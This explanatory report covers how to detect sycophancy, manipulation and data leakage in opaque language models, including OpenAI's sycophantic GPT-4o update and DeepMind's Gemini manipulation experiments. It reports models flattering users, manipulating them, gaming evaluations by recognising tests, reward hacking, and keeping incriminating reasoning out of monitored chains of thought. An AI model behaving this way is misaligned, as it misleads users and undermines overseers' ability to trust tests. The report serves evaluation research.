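# Detecting manipulation, data leakage and sycophancy in opaque language models

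## What does it mean for a deployed language model to be opaque?

A large language model is a computer program that writes text one token (often part of a word) at a time. It uses all the text so far to compute how likely each possible next token is, picks one, and repeats. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models on very large collections of text. They then deploy them in their own chat products or sell access to other businesses, which build them into customer support, tutoring or office software.

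A deployed model is opaque when the person relying on it cannot see why it produced an output. Most users are always in this position, and for many requests it does little harm. Someone who asks for a recipe, for example, can taste the result. Opacity becomes a problem when a bad answer looks the same as a good one. This can happen when a model tells users what they want to hear (sycophancy), influences them in ways that get around their judgement (manipulation), or passes sensitive information to someone who should not have it (data leakage).

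### Two sources of opacity

Part of the difficulty lies in the computation. Training sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns input into output. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) used four language models with between 24 and 72 billion weights each. To produce a token, a model passes its input through a stack of layers. Each layer combines the numbers it receives with its own weights and passes the resulting numbers, called activations, to the next layer. The last layer gives a score for every possible next token, which the program turns into a probability.

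A language model calculates its output with ordinary arithmetic, which anyone who holds the weights can repeat. But nobody chose the weights individually or labeled what each one does. A person could follow the whole calculation behind "Yes, your plan is sound" without learning whether the model said yes because of the plan's merits or because the user was evidently proud of it.

The second source of opacity is the provider's decision to keep a model's weights private. Most people who use a commercial model reach it over the internet, while the weights stay on the company's servers. Such a model is called "closed-weight". A model is "open-weight" if its developer has published the weights for anyone to copy. Goyal and colleagues note that companies with closed models cite trade secrets and the private information that deeper access could expose. This worry has some basis, since outsiders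 have used ordinary query access alone to extract training data and to train cheaper imitations of a model. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, add that token probabilities alone can let someone work out a model's size and parts of its design.

The distinction between secrecy and complexity predates chatbots. *How the machine thinks*, an article about spam filters, credit scoring and similar systems, describes three forms of opacity, which are deliberate secrecy, technical illiteracy, and the opacity that comes with machine learning and its scale. Secrecy and complexity need different remedies. A contract or a law can end secrecy without making the computation easier to interpret. Progress in interpreting computations doesn't help an auditor who cannot access the activations.

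### What there is to see

A language model's answer comes at the end of a longer text. Before the user's first message, the model usually reads a system prompt, which contains standing instructions from whoever deploys it, such as "You are the assistant of an insurance company; do not discuss competitors." Many current models then write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before answering.

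There is much more to observe when the model works as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by calling tools such as a browser, a file system or email. Suppose a user asks an agent to move a dental appointment. The model writes a request to the calendar tool, and the surrounding software runs the request and returns the result as text. The model reads the result, perhaps reasons some more, and calls the email tool to write to the dental practice. After a few such rounds, it tells the user that the appointment is now on Thursday.

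That closing message is the agent's final report. The trajectory is the full record of the run: messages, tool calls, tool results and, if it was kept, the written reasoning. The reasoning is often missing. OpenAI's guide for software developers, *Reasoning models*, illustrates a multi-step conversation in which each step's inputs and outputs carry over to the next step, but its reasoning does not.

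The model generates text using its weights and activations. Its training data shaped the weights, and the model may be able to reproduce some of that data.

### Who can see it

Researchers grade access to a model using terms borrowed from software testing. Black-box access allows someone only to send inputs and read outputs. Most people have this kind of access to ChatGPT, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. White-box access allows someone to inspect or alter the model's weights and activations. Grey-box access falls between the two, for instance when someone can see token probabilities but not the weights. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) add "outside-the-box" access, which covers material about how the developer built and deployed the model, including source code, training data and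 internal test results.

The boundary between black-box and grey-box access is not settled. Charnock and colleagues list the raw chain of thought under black-box access, while Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, put it under grey-box. A report that an auditor "had black-box access" can therefore leave unclear whether the auditor read the model's reasoning. On the strict definition, black-box access does not include the raw reasoning.

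The table shows the usual position for a closed-weight model that one company develops and another builds into a product.

| | User | Business deploying the model | Developer | Outside auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs | Own conversations | Its customers' conversations, if it keeps them | Conversations on its servers, subject to privacy terms | Answers to the auditor's own tests |
| System prompt | Usually hidden | Writes it | Can see it where terms allow | If disclosed |
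| Chain of thought | A summary at most | A summary at most | Raw text | Raw text, by agreement |
| Trajectory | Final report and perhaps some steps | Messages, tool calls and results, without raw reasoning | The part that passes through its servers | The auditor's own test runs; real ones only if shown |
| Activations and weights | No | No | Yes | Rarely |
| Training data | No | No | Yes | Summaries or selected parts, if any |

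Businesses that pay for a model see more than their customers do in some respects, because they write the system prompt and connect the tools, but they cannot see the model's raw reasoning. OpenAI does not expose the raw reasoning tokens of the models it hosts and offers an optional summary instead. Businesses still pay for the hidden tokens, which make up 1,024 of the 1,186 output tokens in one sample response in OpenAI's guide. Anthropic similarly never gives businesses Claude's raw chain of thought, and many Claude models omit even the summary unless the business asks for it.

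Open-weight models are less opaque to those who run them. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to people who run its open-weight model how to process reasoning text that its hosted models do not provide. A business running such a model on its own machines can also record the activations, but it cannot see the training data unless the developer publishes that too.

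The developer sees the most, but not everything. When a tool runs on the business's own computers, the developer sees only what the business's software sends back. Some customers also arrange for the developer to retain none of their data. OpenAI can then return the model's reasoning in encrypted form, and the customer sends it back with the next request. This may leave neither side with a readable record of the reasoning.

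An outside auditor's access depends almost entirely on the agreement with the developer. A journalist testing a public chatbot sees what any user sees. Charnock and colleagues found that companies often give the evaluators they invite black-box access, sometimes with chains of thought, for days rather than weeks. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had access to the raw chain of thought when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what METR published.

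Some arrangements now promise auditors more access. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Its announcement, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, promises access to saved versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, among other things, depending on what each evaluation needs. One of the four, Goodfire, is to examine model internals. However, Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information from another assessor, Apollo Research, on grounds of security or intellectual property. People still disagree about how much access an auditor needs.

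### The three failures

Sycophancy is fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, in a way that makes the answer less accurate or harms the user's interests. For example, a tenant writes that she is sure her landlord must return the full deposit, and the model agrees, even though the lease she pasted in contradicts this. Sycophancy differs from politeness, because a polite model can still give the user bad news.

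Manipulation is influence that works by bypassing or weakening a person's reasoning rather than by giving reasons and evidence. For example, a man tells a companion chatbot that he is going to bed, and it replies that it will be lonely all night and that he always leaves when things get good. He stays another hour, although the message gave him no reason to. The line between persuasion and manipulation is harder to draw than this example suggests.

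Data leakage occurs when sensitive information reaches a person or system that should not have it. The information can come from the model's training data, such as a private phone number that the model reproduces, or from material the model handles in use. For example, an employee might ask an AI office assistant who is free on Friday and learn that a colleague has a hospital appointment. The assistant may well have been right to read the colleague's calendar, but it should not have told the employee about the appointment.

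Manipulation, data leakage and sycophancy overlap in practice. A shopping assistant that praises a customer's taste just before recommending the more expensive coat is arguably being both sycophantic and manipulative. Sycophancy can also cause a leak, as when a model hands over a file because a caller insists that he is authorised to see it. A manipulative chatbot might coax people into revealing things they would otherwise keep private.

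Sycophancy, manipulation and data leakage are failures for different reasons. Sycophancy is a failure because the user's views influence the answer, and manipulation is a failure because of how a message changes someone's mind. Leakage depends on where information ends up, whether or not anyone intended it to go there. A model that copies a customer's address into the wrong form has leaked data, as has one that an attacker tricked into sending it.

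### Why a single output gives so little away

Suppose now that the law on deposits in the tenant's city really is unclear. The model's agreement with her is then plausible, and a reader who sees only that answer has no grounds to object. To judge whether the answer is sycophantic, the reader would also need to know what the model would have answered if she had said she expected to lose the money. Evidence of sycophancy is a difference between the model's answers to the same question when the user states different beliefs but the facts stay the same, and a single conversation shows only one of those answers. Even such a difference is not proof, because a user's statement sometimes carries information. If the tenant says that she has read the lease and found a clause in her favour, the model has some reason to change its answer.

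A manipulative message can be true. Suppose a booking assistant correctly tells a hesitating customer that eleven other people have looked at the same hotel room today. The customer sees only this message, but whether it is useful information or pressure depends on whether the assistant mentions the figure only to customers who hesitate, whether it fails to mention that forty similar rooms are still free, and whether its system prompt tells it to create urgency. The business could answer all of these questions, but it may also be the party that profits from the pressure.

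A model can leak data without the leak appearing in its reply. Suppose a user asks an agent to find a pharmacy that is open late, and the agent types her name and diagnosis into the search box of an unfamiliar website. She sees only a list of pharmacies, because the leak is in a tool call, which only someone with access to the trajectory can read. Even when a leak does appear in the reply, the reader may not recognise it, because a phone number copied from training data looks much like an invented one.

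So the evidence that would settle whether one of these failures occurred usually exists outside the answer, or someone could produce it. Detection methods are different ways of getting that evidence.

### Ways of getting at the evidence

Behavioural tests need the least from the provider. Researchers give a model a series of questions or scenarios and analyse its responses, as NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) describes. They can ask the tenant's question a thousand times, changing only what she claims to believe. Red-teaming is a search for inputs that cause bad behaviour, either by people experimenting with the model or by programs that generate many attempts.

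An auditor systematically examines a company's technology, records and claims to check whether the claims are accurate or whether the company meets a given standard. An audit can use any of the other methods that the auditor's access allows.

Interpretability researchers study a model's internal computation. One common tool is a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's activations to predict a property of the output, such as whether an answer is sycophantic. Probes require at least some access to the activations, which almost no users of a closed model have.

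The chain of thought is easier to read because it is already in words. *Monitor AI's Decision-Making Black Box* (Crouse, 2025) reports on a proposal by researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other institutions to monitor this text for signs that a model intends to misbehave, for instance by manipulating users. However, the chain of thought is itself model output, so someone has to establish how far it reflects what produced the answer.

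Logging means keeping records of conversations, tool calls, and changes an agent made to files or accounts during real use. Logs can show what happened to actual users, including in situations that researchers didn't think to test. They also hold a lot of sensitive data, which gives companies a reason to keep them briefly and show them to few people.

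## Can behavioural tests catch sycophancy before release?

Testers need only black-box access to look for sycophancy, because the evidence is a difference between two answers that they can prompt the model to give. Researchers have published such tests since at least 2023. Even so, in April 2025 OpenAI released a plainly sycophantic update to ChatGPT after several kinds of review, none of which measured sycophancy.

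### How a sycophancy test works

The tester asks a question and records the answer, then asks again with a user's view added. The view can come with the question, as in "I think the capital of Australia is Sydney, but what is it?" It can also come after the model has answered, as in "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The tester repeats this over many questions and counts how often the answer changes.

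If a model's first answer was a lucky guess, a changed answer is weak evidence of sycophancy. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) therefore counts only multiple-choice questions that the model answers correctly both before and after the options are swapped.

Some answers also change without any pressure, because the program picks tokens partly at random and any second request can lead to a different answer. The tester needs a control to measure this. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, Huang and Zhang (2026) run each conversation twice, once with the user's objection and once with only that line deleted. Another possible control is a neutral request to answer again.

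Here is the arithmetic with invented numbers. A model answers 200 questions correctly. After an objection it abandons 46 of those answers, which is 23%. After a neutral repeat of the question it abandons 14, which is 7%. The effect of the objection is the difference:

23% − 7% = 16 percentage points

A tester who reported 23% would be attributing to the objection changes that happen without it. Recording only a model's most likely answer to each question can also mislead, because a model that gives way one time in five would appear never to give way. For this reason, *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (Gupta, Jindal and colleagues, 2026) collected 20 answers to each question.

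The wording of objections can change the result of a sycophancy test. In SycEval, a published test, objections raised before the model answers changed more answers than objections raised afterwards. But at the two mildest of SycEval's four strengths of objection, only the early objections named a particular answer ("I think the answer is B"). Gupta and colleagues wrote late objections that named one too. They found that naming an answer raised the share of replies that matched the user's claim by 14.1 to 49.5 percentage points. When both kinds of objection named an answer, the early ones had less effect than the late ones in three of five set-ups, the reverse of SycEval's result. These experiments used small open-weight models, so the effect sizes may not carry over to commercial ones, but the mismatch in wording affects any model scored with SycEval.

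A test that only counts changed answers can't distinguish sycophancy from correction. Huang and Zhang gave six models arithmetic problems and then pushed back on both right and wrong answers. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 often redid the calculation. The share of its replies with written working rose from 15% to between 70% and 91% under four of the six polite wordings, and most of those replies ended with the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly switched without showing any new working, and when the user stated an opposing opinion, it abandoned correct answers more often than wrong ones.

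Many questions people ask chatbots have no correct answer for the model to abandon. For these, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared models' responses with people's in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They gave 11 models thousands of requests for personal advice, and an LLM judge (a language model used as a grader) decided whether each reply endorsed what the user had done. The models endorsed users' actions 49% more often than human advisers did. The requests included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had decided that all of these posters had, but the models sided with them in 51% of cases. One poster had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. According to The Decoder, the top human reply explained that visitors should take their rubbish home, while OpenAI's GPT-4o praised the poster's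 intentions and called the lack of bins unfortunate.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest account of a GPT-4o update that made the model more sycophantic. GPT-4o was then a main model in ChatGPT, and OpenAI had made five major updates to it in about a year, including this one.

OpenAI updates a model by training it further. The model writes replies to prompts, a set of reward signals scores them for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For the April update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also changed how the model used memory (facts kept from a user's earlier conversations) and added newer data. Each change had looked beneficial alone. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened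 the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs data probably made this worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

The update then went through four kinds of review.

| Review | What OpenAI looked at | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Offline tests | Replies to fixed sets of prompts on maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
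| Expert spot checks | How the model came across to experienced staff in conversation | Some testers said it felt "slightly off" |
| Safety tests | Mainly direct harm by malicious users, plus high-stakes topics such as suicide and health | Did not stop the release |
| A/B tests | Ratings and usage among a small group of users who received the new version | Users seemed to like it |

None of the tests that OpenAI ran before deployment tracked sycophancy. Its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model, but that work was not yet part of the release process. OpenAI had not told its expert testers to look for sycophancy either, and some of them were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good test results against a vague misgiving, and it decided to release the model based on the results.

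The programmer Simon Willison (2025), in a blog post also titled *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, considered this the biggest mistake. Lambert (2025), who writes about how companies train language models, was more forgiving in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*. He estimated that OpenAI had something like hundreds of signals to check, nearly all of them favourable, in a field where people learn to trust what they can measure. A sycophancy test would have helped by turning the testers' unease into a number that OpenAI could weigh alongside the other signals.

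OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. Users soon posted alarming replies. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) records one exchange in which a user said they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them for speaking their truth. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as it should. The company changed the system prompt late that night to reduce the damage, and on Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

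A standard sycophancy test might not have stopped the release. OpenAI described a model that validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. A model can do all of that without abandoning a correct answer, so a test made of factual questions and objections might have shown little. Cheng and colleagues measure the share of replies that endorse what the user did, which is closer to what went wrong. OpenAI also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, and Lambert points out that testers would have to invent a huge range of user histories to cover them.

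OpenAI promised to treat behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B results look good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Three months later, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only general summaries of its fixes and had not arranged for independent verification.

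### Why user approval is a poor detector

OpenAI's A/B tests gave real users the new model, but they recorded whether those users were pleased. Cheng and colleagues' experiments suggest that such evidence can lead to the wrong conclusion.

The experiments had 2,405 participants. About two thirds imagined themselves in one of four disputes in which Reddit readers had judged the person to be in the wrong. They then read a reply that either took their side or agreed with the Reddit readers. The other 800 discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. Researchers had set up the chatbot to either endorse or disapprove of the participant's behaviour.

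Across the three experiments, people who got the sycophantic advice rated themselves 25% to 62% more in the right than people who got the critical advice, and they were 10% to 28% less willing to apologise or make amends. They also rated the advice 9% to 15% higher in quality. Where the researchers compared the two kinds of reply on trust and future use, participants trusted the sycophantic adviser more and were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. A developer relying only on these ratings would have chosen the sycophantic adviser, even though it made people less willing to make amends.

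Participants did not seem to notice the sycophancy. In the 2025 preprint of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues report that participants called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" or "fair" about as often as they did the critical one.

In the live experiment, however, the critical chatbot was instructed to treat the user's behaviour as unreasonable and morally unacceptable, so its advice was not balanced. Users may have preferred the sycophantic version partly because they disliked being scolded. The experiments had no neutral adviser, so they cannot show how much users would prefer flattery to tactful honesty.

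OpenAI has since found a way to use user reactions without rewarding the model for them. AI judges search past conversations for points where the user's mood worsens, then examine whether ChatGPT did something wrong. These conversations are about twice as likely to contain breaches of the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. This is a sensible way to find failures that annoy people, but it is much less likely to find a reply that left someone feeling vindicated.

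### What current tests find

Developers now report on sycophancy. Anthropic, for example, has said its Claude 4.5 models score 70% to 85% lower on its sycophancy test than Claude Opus 4.1. That is a large improvement, but outsiders can't tell from a relative figure how often the newer models still give way, or to what kind of pressure.

How often a model changes its answer depends heavily on how the user pushes back. Huang and Zhang gave 11 commercial models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI 240 short moral stories and asked whether the narrator had done something wrong. The user then either stated the opposite view fairly confidently or mildly disputed the answer without stating a view. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of pushback added to the share of changed verdicts, compared with the control.

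| Model | User states the opposite view | User disputes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

A tester who only stated opposing views would find GPT-5 mini very sycophantic and Sonnet 4.6 nearly immune, while one who only disputed answers would find the reverse. Across the ten models in the main comparison, the rankings from the two kinds of pushback had an average correlation of −0.01, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Claude Opus 5 was the exception, barely changing its position under either.

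The choice of questions has a similar effect. Sonnet 5's figure of 25.5 points is an average over all 240 stories, most of which were easy for the models and pulled the averages down. On the ten stories where its own answers had been divided before anyone objected, the figure was 91.7 points. People often seek advice because a case is unclear, so these averages may understate how much sycophancy they meet. However, these stories have no agreed right answers, so a model that changes its verdict on a finely balanced one has not necessarily made a mistake.

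### When the model changes after the test

A test result describes only the model that the tester reached that day. Someone testing ChatGPT in April 2025 could have reached the old model on 23 April, the new one on 26 April, the new one with a revised system prompt early on 28 April, and the old one again on 30 April. OpenAI had not announced the update beforehand because it expected the change to be subtle. The new version did not have its own name, so Lambert had to make one up to write about it. An outsider with a reassuring result from March had no way of knowing that it no longer applied.

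Researchers have more control when they use an API, the interface through which other companies' software sends requests to a model, because developers often sell dated versions through it. Cheng and colleagues state in their preprint that they used the GPT-4o version of 20 November 2024, so readers can tell that they tested the model as it was before the April update. Testing a dated version does not show what ChatGPT's users get, since they receive whichever version OpenAI is currently running, together with its system prompt and their own stored memories.

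Even a developer's published comparisons can shift in this way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with the model, gives scores for older models that may come from later versions of them. OpenAI cautions that these scores may differ from those it published when the older models launched.

An outsider can detect some changes by saving a set of conversations and rerunning it at intervals with the same settings. Huang and Zhang's test suits this well because it replays fixed text and they plan to release the prompts, settings and replies. Single answers vary anyway, so the tester has to compare rates. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model abandons 46 of 200 correct answers in March and 52 in June. That rise of three percentage points could be chance, which can produce a gap of about eight points with samples of this size. If the June figure were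 90, something would almost certainly have changed. The tester should also rerun the neutral repeats, because otherwise a model that had only become more erratic would look more sycophantic.

Repeated testing shows that a model's behaviour changed, but not why. The cause could be new weights, a new system prompt or a different setting on the company's servers. Repeated testing also finds only changes that affect answers to the saved questions. Someone monitoring factual answers in April 2025 might have seen nothing unusual while ChatGPT was congratulating people for stopping their medication.

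### Models that recognise a test

All of these tests rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as it does with real users. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, undermines that assumption. A sycophancy test may be fairly easy to recognise. SycEval's mildest objection, for instance, includes a demand for a "CONCISE response" and ends in three exclamation marks. A model that keeps its answer against such scripted objections but gives in to ordinary users will score very well despite being sycophantic.

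The best-known evidence concerns covert behaviour more generally. In September 2025 Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI reported on training meant to stop models from secretly breaking rules or withholding information. According to a summary in the Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, the training cut covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%, while evaluation awareness rose from 2.3% to 4.5%. A model can recognise a test without writing that it has done so, so the true rise may be larger. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement would persist outside tests, although the measured rise of about two points seems too small to explain a fall of more than twelve.

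Anthropic obtained more direct evidence by altering Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations. According to the same summary, when researchers suppressed a pattern that distinguished tests from ordinary conversation, the model remarked on being tested in between 0% and 40% of cases, down from about 80%. Misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. The model's good conduct therefore depended partly on recognising the test, although it still behaved well in most cases.

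The newest evidence comes from the system card for GPT-6 Astra, in which OpenAI reports on "verbalized metagaming", where the model's chain of thought discusses how someone will grade, reward or monitor it. OpenAI calls it "oversight gaming" only when the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Both measures depend on what the model writes down, and OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. A low count of metagaming would therefore not be very reassuring. Six days after publication, OpenAI added a warning that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings, citing evaluation awareness as one of the reasons.

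Developers have responded by building tests out of real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) describes OpenAI's method. The company takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a message from the user. The unreleased model writes the next reply, and an LLM judge checks it for specified kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI uses the rate of misbehaviour in these replies as a forecast, which it can compare with the real rate after release.

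The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Signs of evaluation awareness were about as common in the replayed conversations as in real use, and much rarer than in traditional tests. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's older tests, which used deliberately difficult prompts, predicted it correctly in 7 of 13.

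The forecasts of exact rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, they beat the assumption that rates would stay the same in only 11 of 20 categories. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, especially in how tools behave, which better engineering might fix.

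The method also tests only one reply at a time, so it may miss a model that becomes more agreeable over a long conversation as the user responds to it. Apart from a separate search for new kinds of misbehaviour, it measures only what someone tells the judge to look for. OpenAI says the technique suits any property of a deployed model, which would include sycophancy if someone wrote a sound grading prompt for it. The A/B tests of April 2025 also used real conversations, but they failed to catch sycophancy because OpenAI was measuring approval.

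Outside testers, who lack access to OpenAI's private conversations, can instead replay conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. Williams and colleagues found that forecasts based on WildChat were weaker than those based on OpenAI's own data but still informative. An outside tester could use it to compare several companies' models on the same realistic conversations, if the companies allow access before release.

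## How can covert manipulation be measured?

A tester can look for sycophancy by comparing two of a model's answers. Manipulation is harder to measure because it depends on how a message influences its reader. Researchers can search a model's messages for manipulative techniques, or they can check whether people who read the messages change their minds. In 2026 a team at Google DeepMind did both in the same experiments and found that the two methods often gave conflicting results.

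### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) uses "persuasion" for any attempt to change what someone believes or does. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts and sound reasons, and it succeeds only if these survive the person's scrutiny. Manipulation avoids or weakens that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias. Deception is the kind of manipulation that deliberately creates a false belief.

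Suppose a shop uses a chatbot to sell extended warranties for washing machines. The chatbot persuades rationally if it tells a customer how often the machine fails and what a repair costs. It manipulates her if it asks what sort of parent would risk leaving her children without clean clothes. It deceives her if it says the manufacturer's guarantee lasts six months when it actually lasts two years.

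Other researchers define manipulation differently. *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026) defines it as covert, strategic influence towards a goal that the manipulator already has. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (Zaman, Nordby and Heiding, 2026) makes no claims about a model's intentions, and counts as manipulation any output that distorts, withholds or arranges information in a way that undermines an informed decision. This definition is easier to apply with black-box access, because a tester doesn't have to establish what the model was trying to do.

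Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. Process harm occurs whenever someone tries to bypass another person's judgement, even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the person changes a belief or action and is worse off as a result. A customer who ignores the remark about parents has suffered process harm, while one who buys a warranty she doesn't need has suffered both. The corresponding measures are propensity, which is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and efficacy, which is how often people change their beliefs or behaviour.

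Article 5 of the EU AI Act bans AI practices that use subliminal techniques or exploit people's vulnerabilities only when they cause, or are likely to cause, "significant harm". Researchers cannot ethically inflict significant harm on volunteers, so an experiment can at most provide indirect evidence that a model would break this rule. Akbulut and colleagues measured much milder outcomes, partly for this reason and partly because small harms to many individuals can add up to a large one for society.

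### The Gemini 3 Pro experiments

The team ran nine experiments on Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people, covering public policy, finance and health in the UK, the US and India. In the policy experiments, participants considered a proposal such as replacing India's farm subsidies with an annual cash payment. In finance, they divided an imaginary sum between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, such as a fast-acting sleep tablet that often causes grogginess and a slower one with few side effects.

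Participants first rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100. The researchers then randomly assigned about a third of them to a control group, who read flip cards arguing for one side. Everyone else chatted with Gemini for at least five rounds. The system prompt always gave the model a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy. Under "explicit steering", the prompt also included instructions to use particular manipulative techniques. Under "non-explicit steering", it instead included instructions not to invent facts or deceive the participant.

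The flip cards were as one-sided as the model's goal, so the experiments show what a conversation adds to reading slanted material, not how manipulation compares with balanced advice.

Participants then rated their view again. The researchers counted a belief as strengthened if someone who was neutral or already on the promoted side moved at least halfway to that end of the scale, for example from 60 to 80. They counted it as flipped if someone on the other side crossed the midpoint. Participants could also act on their view by donating part of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, staking an extra $1 on their investment plan, or giving up some of their bonus for a trial of the supplement. They learned only at the end that the campaign groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

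To measure propensity, an LLM judge read Gemini's replies in the policy experiments and looked for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to fear
- appeals to guilt
- maligning an out-group
- making people doubt their own perception
- making people doubt the sources around them
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

### How many people changed their minds

The table shows the percentage of participants who changed or acted in each way, calculated from the counts that Akbulut and colleagues published.

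| Subject and outcome | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47 | 55 | 56 |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31 | 46 | 49 |
| Policy: donated money | 12 | 15 | 15 |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17 | 42 | 49 |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35 | 62 | 65 |
| Finance: staked money | 52 | 60 | 62 |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58 | 50 | 59 |
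| Health: belief flipped | 46 | 41 | 55 |
| Health: gave up money | 10 | 10 | 11 |

In finance, both kinds of chat had more effect than the cards on all three outcomes. In policy, both changed more beliefs, but the small rise in donations could be due to chance. In health, the only clear gain over the cards was that explicit steering flipped more beliefs.

Akbulut and colleagues report these comparisons as odds ratios. Odds are the number of people who did something divided by the number who did not, so if three people in four change their minds, the odds are 3. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. In the health experiments, 300 people strengthened their belief after chatting with the model under non-explicit steering, and 300 did not. Among those who read the cards, 315 did and 231 did not. The odds ratio is:

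(300 ÷ 300) ÷ (315 ÷ 231) = 1.00 ÷ 1.36 = 0.73

A ratio below 1 means that people were less likely to strengthen their belief after talking to the model than after reading the cards. The result was the opposite in policy and finance. The difference was only narrowly statistically significant. One plausible explanation for it is that participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other subjects, which Akbulut and colleagues think may reflect its built-in caution about medical topics. Another is that the health cards looked like reviews from ordinary users, which people may have found more convincing than the analysts' opinions on the finance cards.

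The largest odds ratio was 4.76, for strengthened beliefs in finance under explicit steering. About three times as many people strengthened their beliefs under explicit steering (49%) as after reading the cards (17%). The odds ratio was high mainly because unusually few people strengthened their beliefs after reading the finance cards. The share who did so under explicit steering was smaller in finance than in policy or health. Flipped beliefs are better evidence that people were easier to sway on finance, because the share was highest there both on its own and relative to the cards.

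Results also varied by country, with participants in India differing significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health and policy experiments, Indian participants strengthened their beliefs less often but were more willing to commit money. A developer who tested only British and American users could therefore misjudge the effect on Indian users and, if they measured only beliefs, might get the direction of the error wrong.

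### Why counting cues did not predict changed minds

The judge found at least one manipulative cue in 30.3% of Gemini's replies under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering. Telling the model to manipulate thus more than tripled the rate of cues in the policy experiments, but it made no significant difference to any of the outcomes there, as the nearly identical figures in the last two columns of the table suggest.

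One likely reason is that the cues were a small part of what the model did. In both conditions it argued for one side, answered questions and responded to what the participant had said. Akbulut and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which models persuaded people mainly through the amount of factual information in their messages. A model can change someone's mind with selected true facts without using any of the eight cues.

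Some cues may also put people off. Participants were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change them where it maligned an out-group or cast doubt on other sources. Counting all the cues together can hide effects in opposite directions. However, the researchers did not assign individual cues at random, so a model might have appealed to guilt because the participant was already resisting. No cue was significantly associated with what people did afterwards.

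The judge's mistakes would also weaken any relationship between cues and outcomes. Its accuracy was 94.8% on examples that experts had labelled as clear cases, but it matched human labels only 57.3% of the time on a harder set made up largely of borderline cases. Experts who reviewed a few of these borderline cases agreed with the judge only slightly more than expected by chance, and agreed even less with lay raters. Akbulut and colleagues take this as a sign that the judge had learned a more stable idea of manipulation than lay people have. They may be right, but such low agreement also suggests that the cues are hard to define.

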